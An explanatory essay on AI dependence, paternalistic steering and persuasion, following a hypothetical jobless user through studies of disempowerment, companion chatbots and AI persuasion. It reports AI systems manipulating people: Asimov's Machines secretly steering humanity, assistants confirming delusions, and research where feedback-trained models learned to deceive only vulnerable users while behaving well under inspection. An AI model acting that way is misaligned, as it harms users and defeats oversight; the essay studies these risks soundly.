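In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) argue that a person's autonomy can vary from one area of life to another, and that in each area it consists of the competence to make informed judgments and values that are really the person's own. A programmer may lose some of her ability to write code unaided, but they think this may not matter if she produces better code with an assistant than she ever did alone. People often give up control over a task to gain more control over the goal it serves. Buijsman and colleagues consider losing control over one's decisions or values much more serious than losing the ability to code or do mental arithmetic.

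By this standard, Mara can safely forget how to fill in a benefit form. Her goal is to keep her flat, and she has more control over that if the claim goes in on time.

Mara needs some way to notice when the help fails. An AI system's mistake is often harder to spot than a broken shovel, because a wrong answer can look just like a right one. Buijsman and colleagues cite research in which people trusted such systems too much or too little because they could not tell right answers from wrong ones. If the system claims the wrong benefit for Mara and she no longer knows how benefits work, she may find out only when the office asks for the money back.

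One remedy is to warn people when a case looks unlike those the system learned from. Another is to have the person and the system work separately. In a study of breast cancer screening that Buijsman and colleagues describe, one radiologist and one AI system examined the scans independently, and the hospital called a patient in if either flagged something suspicious. This detected cancer better than the usual two radiologists did, and the radiologist still practised reading whole scans. Mara could do something similar by estimating what she is owed before looking at the system's figure.

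In *Tools for Conviviality* (1973), the social critic Ivan Illich looked at how a tool changes the society around its users. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) summarises his contrast between convivial tools, which extend a person's autonomy and stay under her control, and industrial tools, which create dependency and "radical monopolies". Illich's standard example of a radical monopoly was the car. Once a town has spread out to suit drivers, people who would rather walk to the shops can't, even though nobody forbade it.

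Similarly, if the system fills in every form, offices have little reason to keep forms short, and within a few years a form might run to ninety pages. Mara then couldn't manage her paperwork without the system, even if she had kept every skill she has now. Looking only at what people can do would miss this, because the task is what would have changed.

O'Neill and colleagues conclude that societies should favour AI that people use as a tool over AI that acts on their behalf. But when the system files Mara's claim, it acts on her behalf, and the money widens her choices. A chatbot that only answers when someone writes to it is more like a tool, yet a lonely person may come to feel unable to do without it. Illich's contrast suggests it is more useful to ask whether someone who turns down the help can still live an ordinary life.

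### What 1.5 million conversations show

Losing control over decisions and values is hard to observe, but Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for it in *Who's in Charge?*, a large study of real conversations. They define a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure her into putting economic needs above the wildlife she cares about. Or she might understand the facts and know what she values, but be short of time and send the council a comment the assistant drafted, which does not express her view.

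Disempowerment differs from dependence. Sharma and colleagues point out that a sailor who uses GPS and forgets how to steer by the stars is no less empowered, and they say that deferring to someone else is not bad in itself. One conversation can also disempower a person who has never used an assistant before. But their definition helps to identify when dependence has gone wrong, because it is based on whether the help moves a person away from the truth or from what she cares about.

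The researchers studied about 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, during one week in December 2025. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Nobody can read a user's true values off a transcript, so the ratings mainly measure potential, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could disempower someone. Anthropic, where two of the four researchers work, gives these rates for severe cases:

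| What the conversation could distort | Severe cases | What counts as severe |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | The assistant confirms a delusion or invents information |
| Value judgments | 1 in 2,100 | The user systematically hands over moral judgment |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life |

Mild cases were far more common than severe ones, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. But an assistant that held 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

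These rates are less certain than they look, because severe cases are so rare that even a small error rate could account for many of them. The severe rate for beliefs amounts to about 1,140 conversations in the sample. If the model wrongly gave that rating to one conversation in 2,000, 750 of these would be mistakes. Sharma and colleagues checked the ratings against human ones, and more than 95 per cent were within one level. That is good agreement overall, but it can't rule out an error rate this small. The filter also wrongly excluded about a tenth of the conversations it should have let through.

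The differences between topics are more convincing because they are larger. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to disempower, as did about 5 per cent of those about health. The figure was under 1 per cent for software development, which came up in roughly 40 per cent of all conversations. Education and careers are also below 1 per cent in Anthropic's chart. On these figures, Mara runs more risk when she talks to the system about her sister than when she asks it for a job application.

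A job application can still misrepresent Mara. Anthropic gives the example of an applicant who sends a cover letter as written, even though it stresses qualifications she isn't sure she has and leaves out why she wants the job. If the system wrote all of Mara's letters, she could end up in an interview defending claims she would never have made.

Some users clearly regretted sending partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write. They came back to say things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Signs that someone had acted against their own values in this way appeared in about 1 in 5,600 conversations. Signs that someone had taken on a false belief were more common, at about 1 in 2,100, but most of these users expressed no regret. Some had ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of the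 belief, and still thought Claude had helped them see the truth.

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower got a larger share of thumbs up than average. The share fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, but stayed above average when they had taken on false beliefs. The simplest explanation is that people like being told that they are right and what to do. However, most users never rate anything, and nobody knows how those who did would have rated a more cautious answer.

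If people like disempowering replies, a company that trains its assistant on their ratings could make such replies more common. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, which scores possible replies during training. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, had Claude answer each one many times, and picked the answers that the preference model scored highest. This didn't make disempowering replies much more or less common.

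The study covers only one company's assistant and treats each conversation separately. Both limits matter a great deal for a system people would use all their lives. Someone who asks forty times a day whether to eat or shower first would appear in the data as forty nearly harmless conversations. The study also counts regret only if a user returns to the same conversation to express it, so its figures for actual harm are probably too low. Researchers have to follow the same people over time to see dependence develop.

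### Wanting it more and liking it less

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied emotional dependence experimentally in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of a chatbot that ranged from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and took a personal interest in the user. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, either about personal matters or about politics. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later.

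The researchers were looking for a pattern seen in addiction, in which people want something more and more while enjoying it less. After the first conversation, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet participants with warm versions felt an average of 6 points sadder when conversations ended than those with cold versions, and this difference grew over the month. They also became more eager to seek AI companionship in future. Their emotional and social health was no better than that of the cold-version group.

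Kirk and colleagues report that 23 per cent of participants showed signs of dependency, meaning that they came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Some people will show this pattern by chance, and participants who had cold versions showed it too, so comparing the groups is more informative. For every 23 people who had a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern. When the warm version also talked about personal matters, it was about one more in every 11. These effects are substantial for a few minutes of use a day, although the pattern is not a diagnosis of addiction.

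The results suggest that the system could be fairly plain with Mara at night without being less useful, since participants found the cold versions just as helpful as the warm ones and came to like them more over the month. But it shouldn't be as cold as possible. Among participants who chose to say goodbye to their chatbot at the end, 16 per cent of those with the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5 per cent for the other versions.

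Heavy users seem to be worse off, but it is hard to say why. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. People who used it more ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and seeing less of other people, even after adjustment for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, so someone who became lonelier during the month might have talked more as a result. The experiment also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one made people lonelier than they would have been without it.

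People may become attached to a chatbot even without intimate conversation. Fang and colleagues asked some participants to discuss personal subjects and others impersonal ones, such as how historical events shaped technology, and let a third group talk about anything. Participants given personal subjects became slightly lonelier but less emotionally dependent than those who could talk about anything. Among people who used the chatbot a lot, impersonal subjects were associated with more dependence.

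Longer studies have their own problems. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, for about a year. Continued companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because users spent less time with people. But only 439 of the 1,182 users answered the second survey. The researchers measured time with other people only in that survey, so they can't tell whether users withdrew from people before or after turning to the chatbot.

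Not every trial finds a problem. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial where 183 people either talked to an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or on people's relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming. A few weeks of light use probably does little harm to most adults. But a system available every night for life would give people far more exposure than any of these trials did.

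### The people she would have asked

Practical help from an AI might also affect people's relationships, because people often take practical problems to each other. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people lose that help. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, 84 per cent of whom used it mostly to get things done. Software blocked more than thirty AI assistants for two weeks in one group and for one day in the other.

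The people who went without for two weeks became less lonely than the others by 0.10 standard deviations, which is a small effect. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in that group ended up less lonely than about 54 per cent of the comparison group. They also saw more people in person and felt better supported. Their working time, mood and general well-being did not change significantly.

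When asked what had been different, some people said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would normally have asked an AI. But this came up in only about 8 per cent of the answers, and in 42 per cent people reported little or no change in their social lives. Others said they had more free time or paid more attention during conversations, so the benefit may have come partly from spending less time on a screen.

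Two weeks after the block ended, the gap in loneliness had grown to 0.16 of a standard deviation. The people who had gone without AI for two weeks also felt more competent and more autonomous than the comparison group, which had not been true when the block ended. But 76 per cent of them answered this last survey, compared with 66 per cent of the comparison group, and the people who dropped out may have differed. Participants also knew which group they were in, and everyone had agreed to give up AI for 40 dollars a week. Anyone who couldn't bear to stop would probably have refused, so the experiment is less informative about people who depend heavily on AI.

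Still, the result suggests that Mara was harmed in a way that measuring her skills wouldn't show. Jonas lost his job on the same day and needed the same payslips from the same closed firm. Without the system she would probably have rung him, and they might have complained about the owner for an hour. The system spared her the search for the payslips, but she and Jonas may not have spoken since.

People who use AI every day often describe it differently. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, visited and interviewed 51 daily users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. Most felt that AI had made them better able to shape their lives. A father in Singapore had used it to learn enough about autism to judge whether his son's clinicians knew what they were doing. A business owner's chatbot promised her a presentation for investors,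 then failed to produce it ten hours before the meeting. She kept using the chatbot because she thought it had helped her leave a religious cult.

These are real benefits if the accounts are accurate, but the researchers could not check whether people had become more capable or just felt that way. Google funded the study and employed several of its authors, and the participants were unusually keen users. Beacock and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gains may be illusory, and that few people felt more able to influence their employers or governments. Several participants also worried about what they were losing. One man caught himself about to ask a chatbot for a simple sum and told himself to do it in his head.

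The people who reported the largest gains tended to have the least stable lives. Angela, an American juggling several jobs, had lost a parent and drifted away from her friends and family. She called her chatbot her advisor and her "big sister", and said her best friend "used to be my ChatGPT". It would be wrong to tell her she should have relied on friends she no longer had, but someone in her position also has the fewest people to notice if the advice is bad. Mara, newly out of work and awake at night, is in a situation more like Angela's than that of the Singaporean teacher in the same study, who has plenty of friends and uses AI to proofread his emails.

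### Would she approve of it on reflection?

Angela would almost certainly say she is glad to rely on her chatbot, and AI companies have begun to give weight to answers like hers. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, accepts that people may rely on Claude for tasks they can't do themselves, but says it matters whether, on reflection, they would endorse doing so. Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn programming. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude may give it while helping the person find support elsewhere. In October 2025, OpenAI added a narrower rule to its Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, telling them to support people's ties to the world around them and to avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance. Both companies also want their models to respect decisions that belong to the user. OpenAI's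 rule names the harm to avoid, so it is easier to follow than Anthropic's, which requires a guess about what someone would think on reflection.

Endorsement is an attractive test because it lets each person judge their own dependence. A single rule about which skills everyone should keep might not suit both Mara and Pavel, the bus cleaner who turned down the engineering course. Mara could be happy never to understand benefit forms but still mind losing the ability to write a letter, and Pavel might feel the opposite.

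But using the system may change what people endorse. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a month with a warm chatbot increased people's wish for AI companionship, while a single conversation did not. If Mara approves of her nightly talks after a year, the talks themselves may be part of the reason. The users who had adopted false beliefs with Claude's help were also pleased with their conversations.

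People often don't notice such changes. Buijsman and colleagues describe an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people wrote about whether social media is good for society, with help from an AI writing assistant that secretly favoured one side. The writers tended to take that side in their posts and when asked for their opinion afterwards. Only 30 per cent noticed the bias when it went against their own view, and 10 per cent when it matched their view. Buijsman and colleagues propose that a change in someone's values is authentic only if she can become aware of it, because otherwise she can't judge whether it fits the person she is.

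Discounting every opinion that the system has influenced would be too strict. Parents and friends shape people's judgment too, often without anyone noticing, and MacIntyre would say that nobody learns to reflect without them. But a person is usually influenced by several people who disagree. Mara's sister can tell her that she has been odd since the spring, and Jonas can tell her that her sister exaggerates. If the system became the main source of advice for all three, they would be much less likely to correct one another.

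Asking Mara before she starts would avoid the system's influence, but she wouldn't yet know what the help is like. Asking after a break seems better. Zhao and colleagues found that people felt more autonomous and competent some time after a two-week break from AI, so a person's view of her own reliance might well change too. Mara could stop the nightly talks for two weeks, discuss it with someone who knows her, and then decide whether to resume them. Her answer would still be influenced, but she would have experienced both ways of living. The system would have to let her take the break without making it needlessly hard, for instance by telling her how much it looks forward to her return.

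She might also find that she can't go a fortnight without the system. That would not prove that her reliance is bad, since a person who needs a hearing aid can't comfortably go a fortnight without one either. That person may wish they didn't need the hearing aid and still be right to wear it. Her reliance should be judged by whether the help leaves her better able to do what she cares about, as a hearing aid clearly does for its wearer.

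### Forms, bad nights and decisions

Mara's dependence on the system for paperwork is the easiest to accept. She doesn't want to be good at benefit forms, and forgetting how they work does her little harm as long as she can spot a mistake and get help elsewhere if the system fails. An office with a telephone and a short form would meet most of those needs. When the system finds the payslips, it could also mention that Jonas probably needs his.

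Comfort is harder to judge because any single night looks fine. Being able to sleep after a terrible week is good for her, and nothing in the trials suggests that one calming conversation does harm. Signs of trouble would appear over months, if she kept wanting the talks even though they no longer helped, or stopped ringing her sister because the system was easier to talk to. The system would be well placed to notice both, and could then tell her and suggest that she ring her sister during the day. Refusing to talk to her until she did would be the same kind of pressure as refusing to write her letters, and at a worse time.

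Whether it is bad for Mara to hand over a decision depends a lot on the decision. If she wants the cheapest way to borrow 400 for a month, she loses nothing by letting the system find it, because she knows what she wants and can check the result against other lenders. The people Sunstein describes, who choose not to choose a pension, are in much the same position. Asking whether to go into debt for her sister's wedding is different. The system can tell her what the trip would cost and how long it would take to pay off. But she may not know how much the wedding matters to her until she has thought about missing it, and if the system tells her to stay at home, she may never find out.

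## Could the system steer people without forcing them?

In Isaac Asimov's short story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), computers called the Machines run the world economy in 2052. People no longer fight wars or go short of what they need. Then the Machines start making small errors. A canal falls behind schedule, and a steel company makes more steel than anyone wants. Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, notices that the errors harm people connected with the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines. He suspects these people of ignoring the Machines' instructions in order to discredit them, and he wants to suppress the society.

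The robot psychologist Susan Calvin tells him that the errors are deliberate. The Machines have worked out that humanity is better off with them in charge, so they are moving their opponents out of influential posts, which does a little harm to a few people. They keep this secret because people would resist if they knew. Disobeying them doesn't help, because a Machine learns how far a particular manager tends to depart from its advice and adjusts its next advice to compensate. The manager then does what the Machine wanted while believing he has defied it.

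The Machines are paternalistic toward everybody except these opponents, whom they harm for the sake of others. They manage everyone else's future without asking. Byerley is horrified that humanity has lost its say in its future. Calvin replies that it never had one, since people were always at the mercy of the economy and the natural world. But unlike a drought, the Machines observe how people respond, then adapt to those responses.

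### Five ways to steer Mara

The system could steer Mara more gently than this. Suppose it has found forty jobs she could get and concluded that she would do best at a call centre ten minutes from her flat. It could set a default and apply there on Friday unless she objects. It could put the call centre at the top of the list, knowing she rarely reads past the fifth entry. It could bring the job up the morning after a letter from her landlord, when she is most anxious about money. It could talk her out of her doubts, using arguments that have worked on her before. Or it could leave out a job on a ferry, because it predicts she would take it and regret it.

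With the first four methods, Mara can still cancel the application, scroll down, wait a week or disagree. With the last, the ferry job remains open to her in theory, but she can't ask about a job she has never heard of. The system has to leave some things out, because nobody could read every vacancy in the country. A decade ago, Facebook's feed showed the average user about 300 of some 1,500 possible posts a day. The important questions are why the system left out the ferry job and whether Mara could find it by asking to see everything.

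Steering of this kind may be weaker than people think. Philipp Koralus (2025) points out in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* that researchers have to work hard to find ways of wording a choice that reliably change what people choose. Some argue that no evidence that nudges work remains after correcting for journals' preference for positive results. But most of that research tested the same nudge on everybody, whereas a system that had known Mara for years could try different nudges until it found what worked on her.

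### The case for choice engines

Sunstein thinks the main advantage of using AI to steer people is that it can treat them individually. *Brave New World?* (Sunstein, 2024) describes how uniform measures often affect the wrong people. Calorie labels seem to influence people with good self-control more than the people they are meant to help. Warning labels on sugary drinks have the same problem, and the average person in a large sample would have paid about a dollar not to see them. Some people would also pay not to receive reports on their energy use. A measure can therefore improve choices on average while mostly upsetting people who didn't need it.

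A choice engine would ask a person about her situation and tastes and then recommend something. Sunstein's main example is buying a car. In one study he cites, buyers gave a dollar of future fuel costs only as much weight as 16 to 39 cents of the purchase price. An engine could show such a buyer that a car costing 800 dollars more would save her 8,000 dollars over ten years. It could rank a few cars as good, better and best for her, and let her decide whether the ranking should count pollution. Sunstein admits that the evidence is mixed, since other studies find that buyers consider fuel costs carefully.

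Some choice engines would restrict people's options. Sunstein distinguishes mild, moderate and high degrees of paternalism. A moderately paternalistic engine for pensions might show an "are you sure?" prompt and require extra clicks before someone could pick a plan with high fees. A highly paternalistic one might allow only the plan it rated best. His claim that choice engines preserve freedom applies to the milder versions.

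Sunstein argued in *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (Sunstein, 2024) that choice engines could save people money and time and protect their health. In *Liberal AI* (Sunstein, 2026), he presents them as a liberal project in the tradition of Mill and the economist Friedrich Hayek, who both thought that outsiders usually know too little to choose well for other people. He argues that AI can supply missing information and correct for bias while respecting people's autonomy and dignity, largely because it can fit its advice to each person.

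A choice engine would clearly improve on how the system handled Mara's loan. As under soft paternalism, it would show her the cost and let her have the loan if she still wanted it, but it would also list cheaper lenders first.

Sunstein also warns that an engine might misjudge people by relying on a few crude facts, such as age and income. It might have biases of its own, since language models show some of the same biases as humans. He warns too that its owners might use its information about people's weaknesses to take their money. Sunstein asked ChatGPT for a manipulative guide to selling an expensive car, and it gave him ten techniques, such as showing even more expensive cars first and quoting the monthly payment instead of the price. Sunstein and Bar-Gill (2026) add in *Algorithmic Harm* that personalisation can both help and harm consumers, and that unsophisticated consumers are especially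 vulnerable. Sunstein wants governments to update consumer protection for AI, for example by restricting hidden fees and options that are clearly worse than others.

These warnings are about engines that work badly or serve someone else. Sunstein's critics are more worried about the engines that work well.

### What people stop learning

Sunstein has long argued that objecting to nudging in general is pointless, because every form has some default and every menu has some order. Even a sunny day or a romantic moon influences what people choose. This resembles Calvin's consolation for Byerley. Koralus replies that, by the same reasoning, the unexplored Amazon would count as a garden. Something will always influence people's choices, but this does not mean that someone should arrange those influences for everybody according to a view of what is good for them.

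Koralus is mainly concerned with how societies learn. Most prices and scientific beliefs emerge from many people trying things and responding to the results, not from a central office, and he thinks the ability to keep correcting mistakes is worth more than any particular answer. He uses pensions as an example. Workers could safely ignore their pensions when employers promised a share of final salary, but that habit became dangerous when those schemes became rare. Enrolling people automatically in a sensible fund helps them today, but it also teaches them to keep ignoring pensions, and the fund may not remain a good choice.

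Suppose the system steers ten thousand former dispatchers away from ferry jobs because earlier recruits regretted taking them. The ferry companies then shorten their shifts, but few dispatchers apply, so few learn whether they would like the work now. The system's prediction that they would regret it still looks sound because few people are testing it. Tailoring the advice to each dispatcher wouldn't help if all of it came from the same outdated model.

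The system could avoid this by occasionally sending a few people to the ferries to see how they get on. It would then be experimenting on them, and they should be told. Koralus thinks that letting a central system revise its own nudges and values would give up even more democratic control. His objection is less persuasive against a system that reports what it has learned and lets people act on it. Mara could read that recruits from three years ago disliked the shifts, then ring a ferry company and ask whether the shifts have changed.

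Personalised steering is also hard for the public to criticise. People can argue about a warning label that is the same on every bottle, but if the system ranks the call centre first for Mara and something else first for Jonas, neither can tell whether it is steering them or just answering their questions. Koralus jokes that everyone might get a notice that their AI "may contain nudges in the public interest", but such a notice would be of little use. A public record of totals across everyone the system advises would be more useful, because people could ask why it had moved, for example, a third of unemployed dispatchers into call centres.

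*Brave New Nudge* is a reply to *Liberal AI* from the Cosmos Institute, an organisation that supports people building AI. It accepts that the choice engine may be right but still objects to it. Sunstein remarks that the words of *On Liberty* are about knowledge but its "music is romantic". The essay argues that he ignores the music, meaning Mill's belief that people develop their judgment by using it. It also distinguishes agency, which is getting what one wants, from autonomy, which is deciding what to want. A choice engine could increase agency while reducing autonomy.

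Sunstein's standard is what a person would choose if she were well informed and free of bias. The difficulty is that somebody has to decide whether Mara's liking for the ferry job is a bias or a preference, and in practice the engine would decide. Over the years, its recommendations and her wishes may converge, and she won't be able to tell which changed to match the other. The essay calls this process a ratchet. The better the engine's advice, the more sensible it is to follow, and the less practice she gets in judging for herself. A dishonest engine could later exploit her habit of following advice.

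The essay's evidence for this decline concerns mathematics practice, programming and how well people judge their own AI-assisted work. It doesn't show that people lose the ability to tell what matters to them. Someone who lets an engine pick her car can still think about her life, and may have more time to do so. The objection is much stronger against a system like Mara's, which advises on every important decision for decades.

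Koralus proposes an AI that asks good questions instead of recommending answers. His model is the philosophy tutor, who makes sure a student has faced the main objections to her view but doesn't mind if she ends up disagreeing with him. On his account, a changed opinion is still a person's own if it would survive the further questions she has reason to consider. In his example, a hurried diner who would normally order fish and vegetables sees a banner announcing the most popular dish and orders that instead, because he is afraid of missing out. The diner would drop that reason if he thought about it for a minute.

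Such an AI might ask Mara what she liked about running the dispatch desk and how she would feel about nights away from home. But questions can steer too, and a tutor who asks only about seasickness and storms will probably discourage her from choosing the ferry. Koralus accepts that a manipulator can look like a philosopher, and says the AI must itself be trying to find the truth. He also wants people to own their AI systems and choose among competing ones, which a single worldwide system would rule out.

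### Which kinds of help people accept

People seem to object less to gentle steering than to an assistant that acts by itself. In *Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS*, Mihale-Wilson (2025) asked 305 people about AI assistants in 23 everyday scenarios that varied in how much the assistant did unprompted. Participants broadly accepted what she calls soft paternalism but consistently resisted fully autonomous action. She seems to use "soft" to describe how gently the assistant intervenes, which is not how philosophers use the word.

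The participants who resisted fully autonomous action by the system did not always think it reduced their own autonomy. They may have resisted for other reasons, such as fear of mistakes. In a companion study with 272 participants, *From Whether to How Much* (Mihale-Wilson, 2025), people most often chose to hand over part of a task and keep the rest. Mara might well prefer that the system fill in a benefit claim and wait for her to send it.

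These are judgments about everyday scenarios, so they may not predict how people would feel after ten years with one system. Acceptance also doesn't show that steering is harmless. People can object only to influence they notice, and a claim filed without permission is easier to notice than the order of a list. *Technology Paternalism and the Reactance Deficit* raises the possibility, for AI in general, that people who don't notice a system restricting them won't feel the urge to resist that normally protects them. To study this, the researchers designed an online experiment in which 137 people shopped for a T-shirt while a budgeting app influenced them to different degrees.

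### Better at persuading than the experts

Personal persuasion has improved the most of the five methods. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 written conversations. In three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with a human or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

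The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points further than the control conversation did. The AI systems moved it 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. No individual human did better than the AI average once the researchers allowed for chance.

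Forty-three of the debaters then practised against the AI and studied what it would have written at each point in their old conversations. They may have improved slightly, but the AI still beat them by 4.1 points. Its messages averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, whereas the debaters had written 54 words in about a minute and a half. The AI lost its lead only when the researchers limited it to the debaters' length and speed.

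Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI won by making more factual claims, about 37 per conversation compared with about 12 when it was limited. Across the groups, the number of claims closely predicted persuasion. But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Coaching increased the debaters' claims by 1.6, or 54 per cent, which implies that coached debaters made only four or five per conversation. The limited AI made more than twice as many and persuaded people no better.

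The participants mostly couldn't tell whether the information they got was true, so more of it wasn't necessarily welcome. False claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and the number of false claims a persuader made had almost no relation to whether people thought it had lied. The system could therefore mislead Mara without making her suspicious, or mislead her by accident.

In the fourth experiment, which used real money, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with an AI or with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with a control conversation, the AI increased the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence.

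Most of these effects faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, 2,782 participants gave their opinions again. The AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. One conversation with an AI evidently has little lasting effect, but the system could raise the call centre with Mara every morning, and nobody has tested whether persuasion accumulates when the same AI keeps returning to a subject.

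It is also unclear how well the results apply to private decisions. The AI's lead over humans was somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about the topic, and Mara knows more about her own life than most people know about government policy. But these AI systems were talking to strangers. As a simple precaution, the system could write briefly and slowly when it disagrees with her about her own life. Doing so removed the AI's advantage over skilled humans in this experiment, and it would give her time to think of an answer.

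### Making people want less

Persuasion can also change what people want, which creates a problem for any system that developers judge by how satisfied people are. Suppose satisfaction is what a person has divided by what she wants:

*S* = *H* / *W*

On some scale of how good a working life is, Mara has 6 and wants 10, so her satisfaction is 6/10, or 0.6. The system could raise what she has to 8 by finding her a better job. This would take 4 units of effort and bring her satisfaction to 0.8. Or it could persuade her to want only 6, which would take 1 unit and bring her satisfaction to 1.0.

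Finding the job adds 0.05 to the score for each unit of effort, while lowering her hopes adds 0.4, eight times as much. To reach 1.0 by improving her work, the system would have to raise what she has to 10, which would take 8 units of effort at the same rate of 2 units per point. Even a system with effort to spare would have no reason to prefer this route, because the measure gives both results the same score.

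The system could learn to discourage Mara without anyone telling it to. If its developers trained it to increase satisfaction, the training would favour the easiest ways of doing so. Without saying anything false, the system might mention how many applicants fail, praise people who are content with little, and stop showing her the better jobs. Helping someone want less is sometimes kind, as when a pianist with a ruined hand has to find another way to live, but Mara could still get the better job.

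The obvious remedy is to judge the system by what Mara wanted at the start. *W* then stays at 10, so lowering her hopes leaves the score at 0.6. Finding her the better job still raises it to 0.8.

But this remedy also penalizes growth. Suppose a year of evening classes in history would leave Mara tired and short of time. Judged by her current wants, the classes would take her from 6 out of 10 to 5, a score of 0.5. They would also make her care about things she now finds dull, and judged by her later wants, she would have 9 out of 10. A system that used only her original wants would steer her away from the classes, because she already scores 0.6. A system that used her later wants would score the classes at 0.9, but it would score lowering her hopes at 1.0 and prefer that.

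Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show that this problem is general. They let *θ* stand for a person's state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and *R* for how highly she rates what happens. If *x*ₜ is what happens at time *t*, a system might try to maximise either of two totals:

*U*₁ = Σ *R*(*x*ₜ; *θ*ₜ)

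*U*₂ = Σ *R*(*x*ₜ; *θ*₀)

The first evaluates each moment by what the person wants then, and the second uses what she wanted at the beginning throughout.

In their example, an AI can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. He hates the idea at first, so the first exposure scores −100. It also turns him into a believer, so each later exposure scores 100. The total is zero after two exposures and 100 after three, so a system that maximises the first total keeps exposing him if the period allows three or more exposures. The second total would protect Bob only if the system recorded his wants before he became a believer. If it recorded them afterwards, it would keep showing him conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues also describe a therapy chatbot that keeps encouraging a man's unhealthy ways of thinking because he approved of them when it first learned his preferences. Goals that Mara writes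 down could hold her back in the same way unless she can revise them.

They compare eight ways of deciding whether to count the earlier self's wants, the later self's or some combination, and find a flaw in each. Some reward influence that people would object to. Others are so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable course. The mathematics can't settle the matter alone, because the same numbers can describe a harmful change or a welcome one, depending on what they represent. Similarly, history classes and lowered hopes both leave Mara more satisfied by a standard she didn't start with, but they differ in how she came to change and whether she had a say in it.

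Planning less far ahead helps to some extent. The system loses something at first by making Bob a believer and gains only later, so a system that looked just one step ahead wouldn't do it. But Carroll and colleagues warn that planning over short periods can create other incentives to influence people, and a system meant to help people develop has to plan years ahead. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people help one another in acceptable ways without having solved this problem.

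Later experiments suggest the danger is more than theoretical. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models to win approval from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate and deceive them. Even when only 2 per cent of the simulated users could be manipulated, the models learned to identify those users and behaved properly with the rest. Real people may be harder to fool, but an inspector who tested such a model on a few ordinary users would probably find nothing wrong.

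### Honest influence and manipulation

Honest influence gives a person reasons she can examine and reject, while manipulation gets around her judgment or exploits a weakness in it, for example by frightening or rushing her. One test is whether the influence would still work if she knew what the system was doing and why. Suppose Mara asks about her chances of getting a job she wants, and the system tells her that two in three applicants fail the interview. The figure would still inform her decision if she knew why the system gave it. Now suppose the system mentions the same figure every few days because she will be easier to satisfy once she gives up. If she knew that, she would probably be furious, and she would discount the figure.

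The test shows why an influence can be manipulative even if every statement is true. It also allows a lot of strong persuasion. A friend who cries and begs Mara not to take the loan isn't manipulating her if both the tears and the danger are real. Mill would have permitted this kind of pleading.

Defaults are harder to classify. If the system tells Mara that it will apply to the call centre for her on Friday unless she objects, it is honest about what it is doing, but the default may still work only because she is too tired to reply. The system should therefore use such defaults only where a mistake is easy to undo. She can withdraw a job application more easily than she can give up a tenancy she has signed.

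An AI can also bypass people's judgment by making more claims than they can check. Nobody could check 37 claims in a quarter of an hour, even if the AI made them all honestly. If Mara agrees because she has run out of replies, the system has worn her down without convincing her.

### What European law forbids

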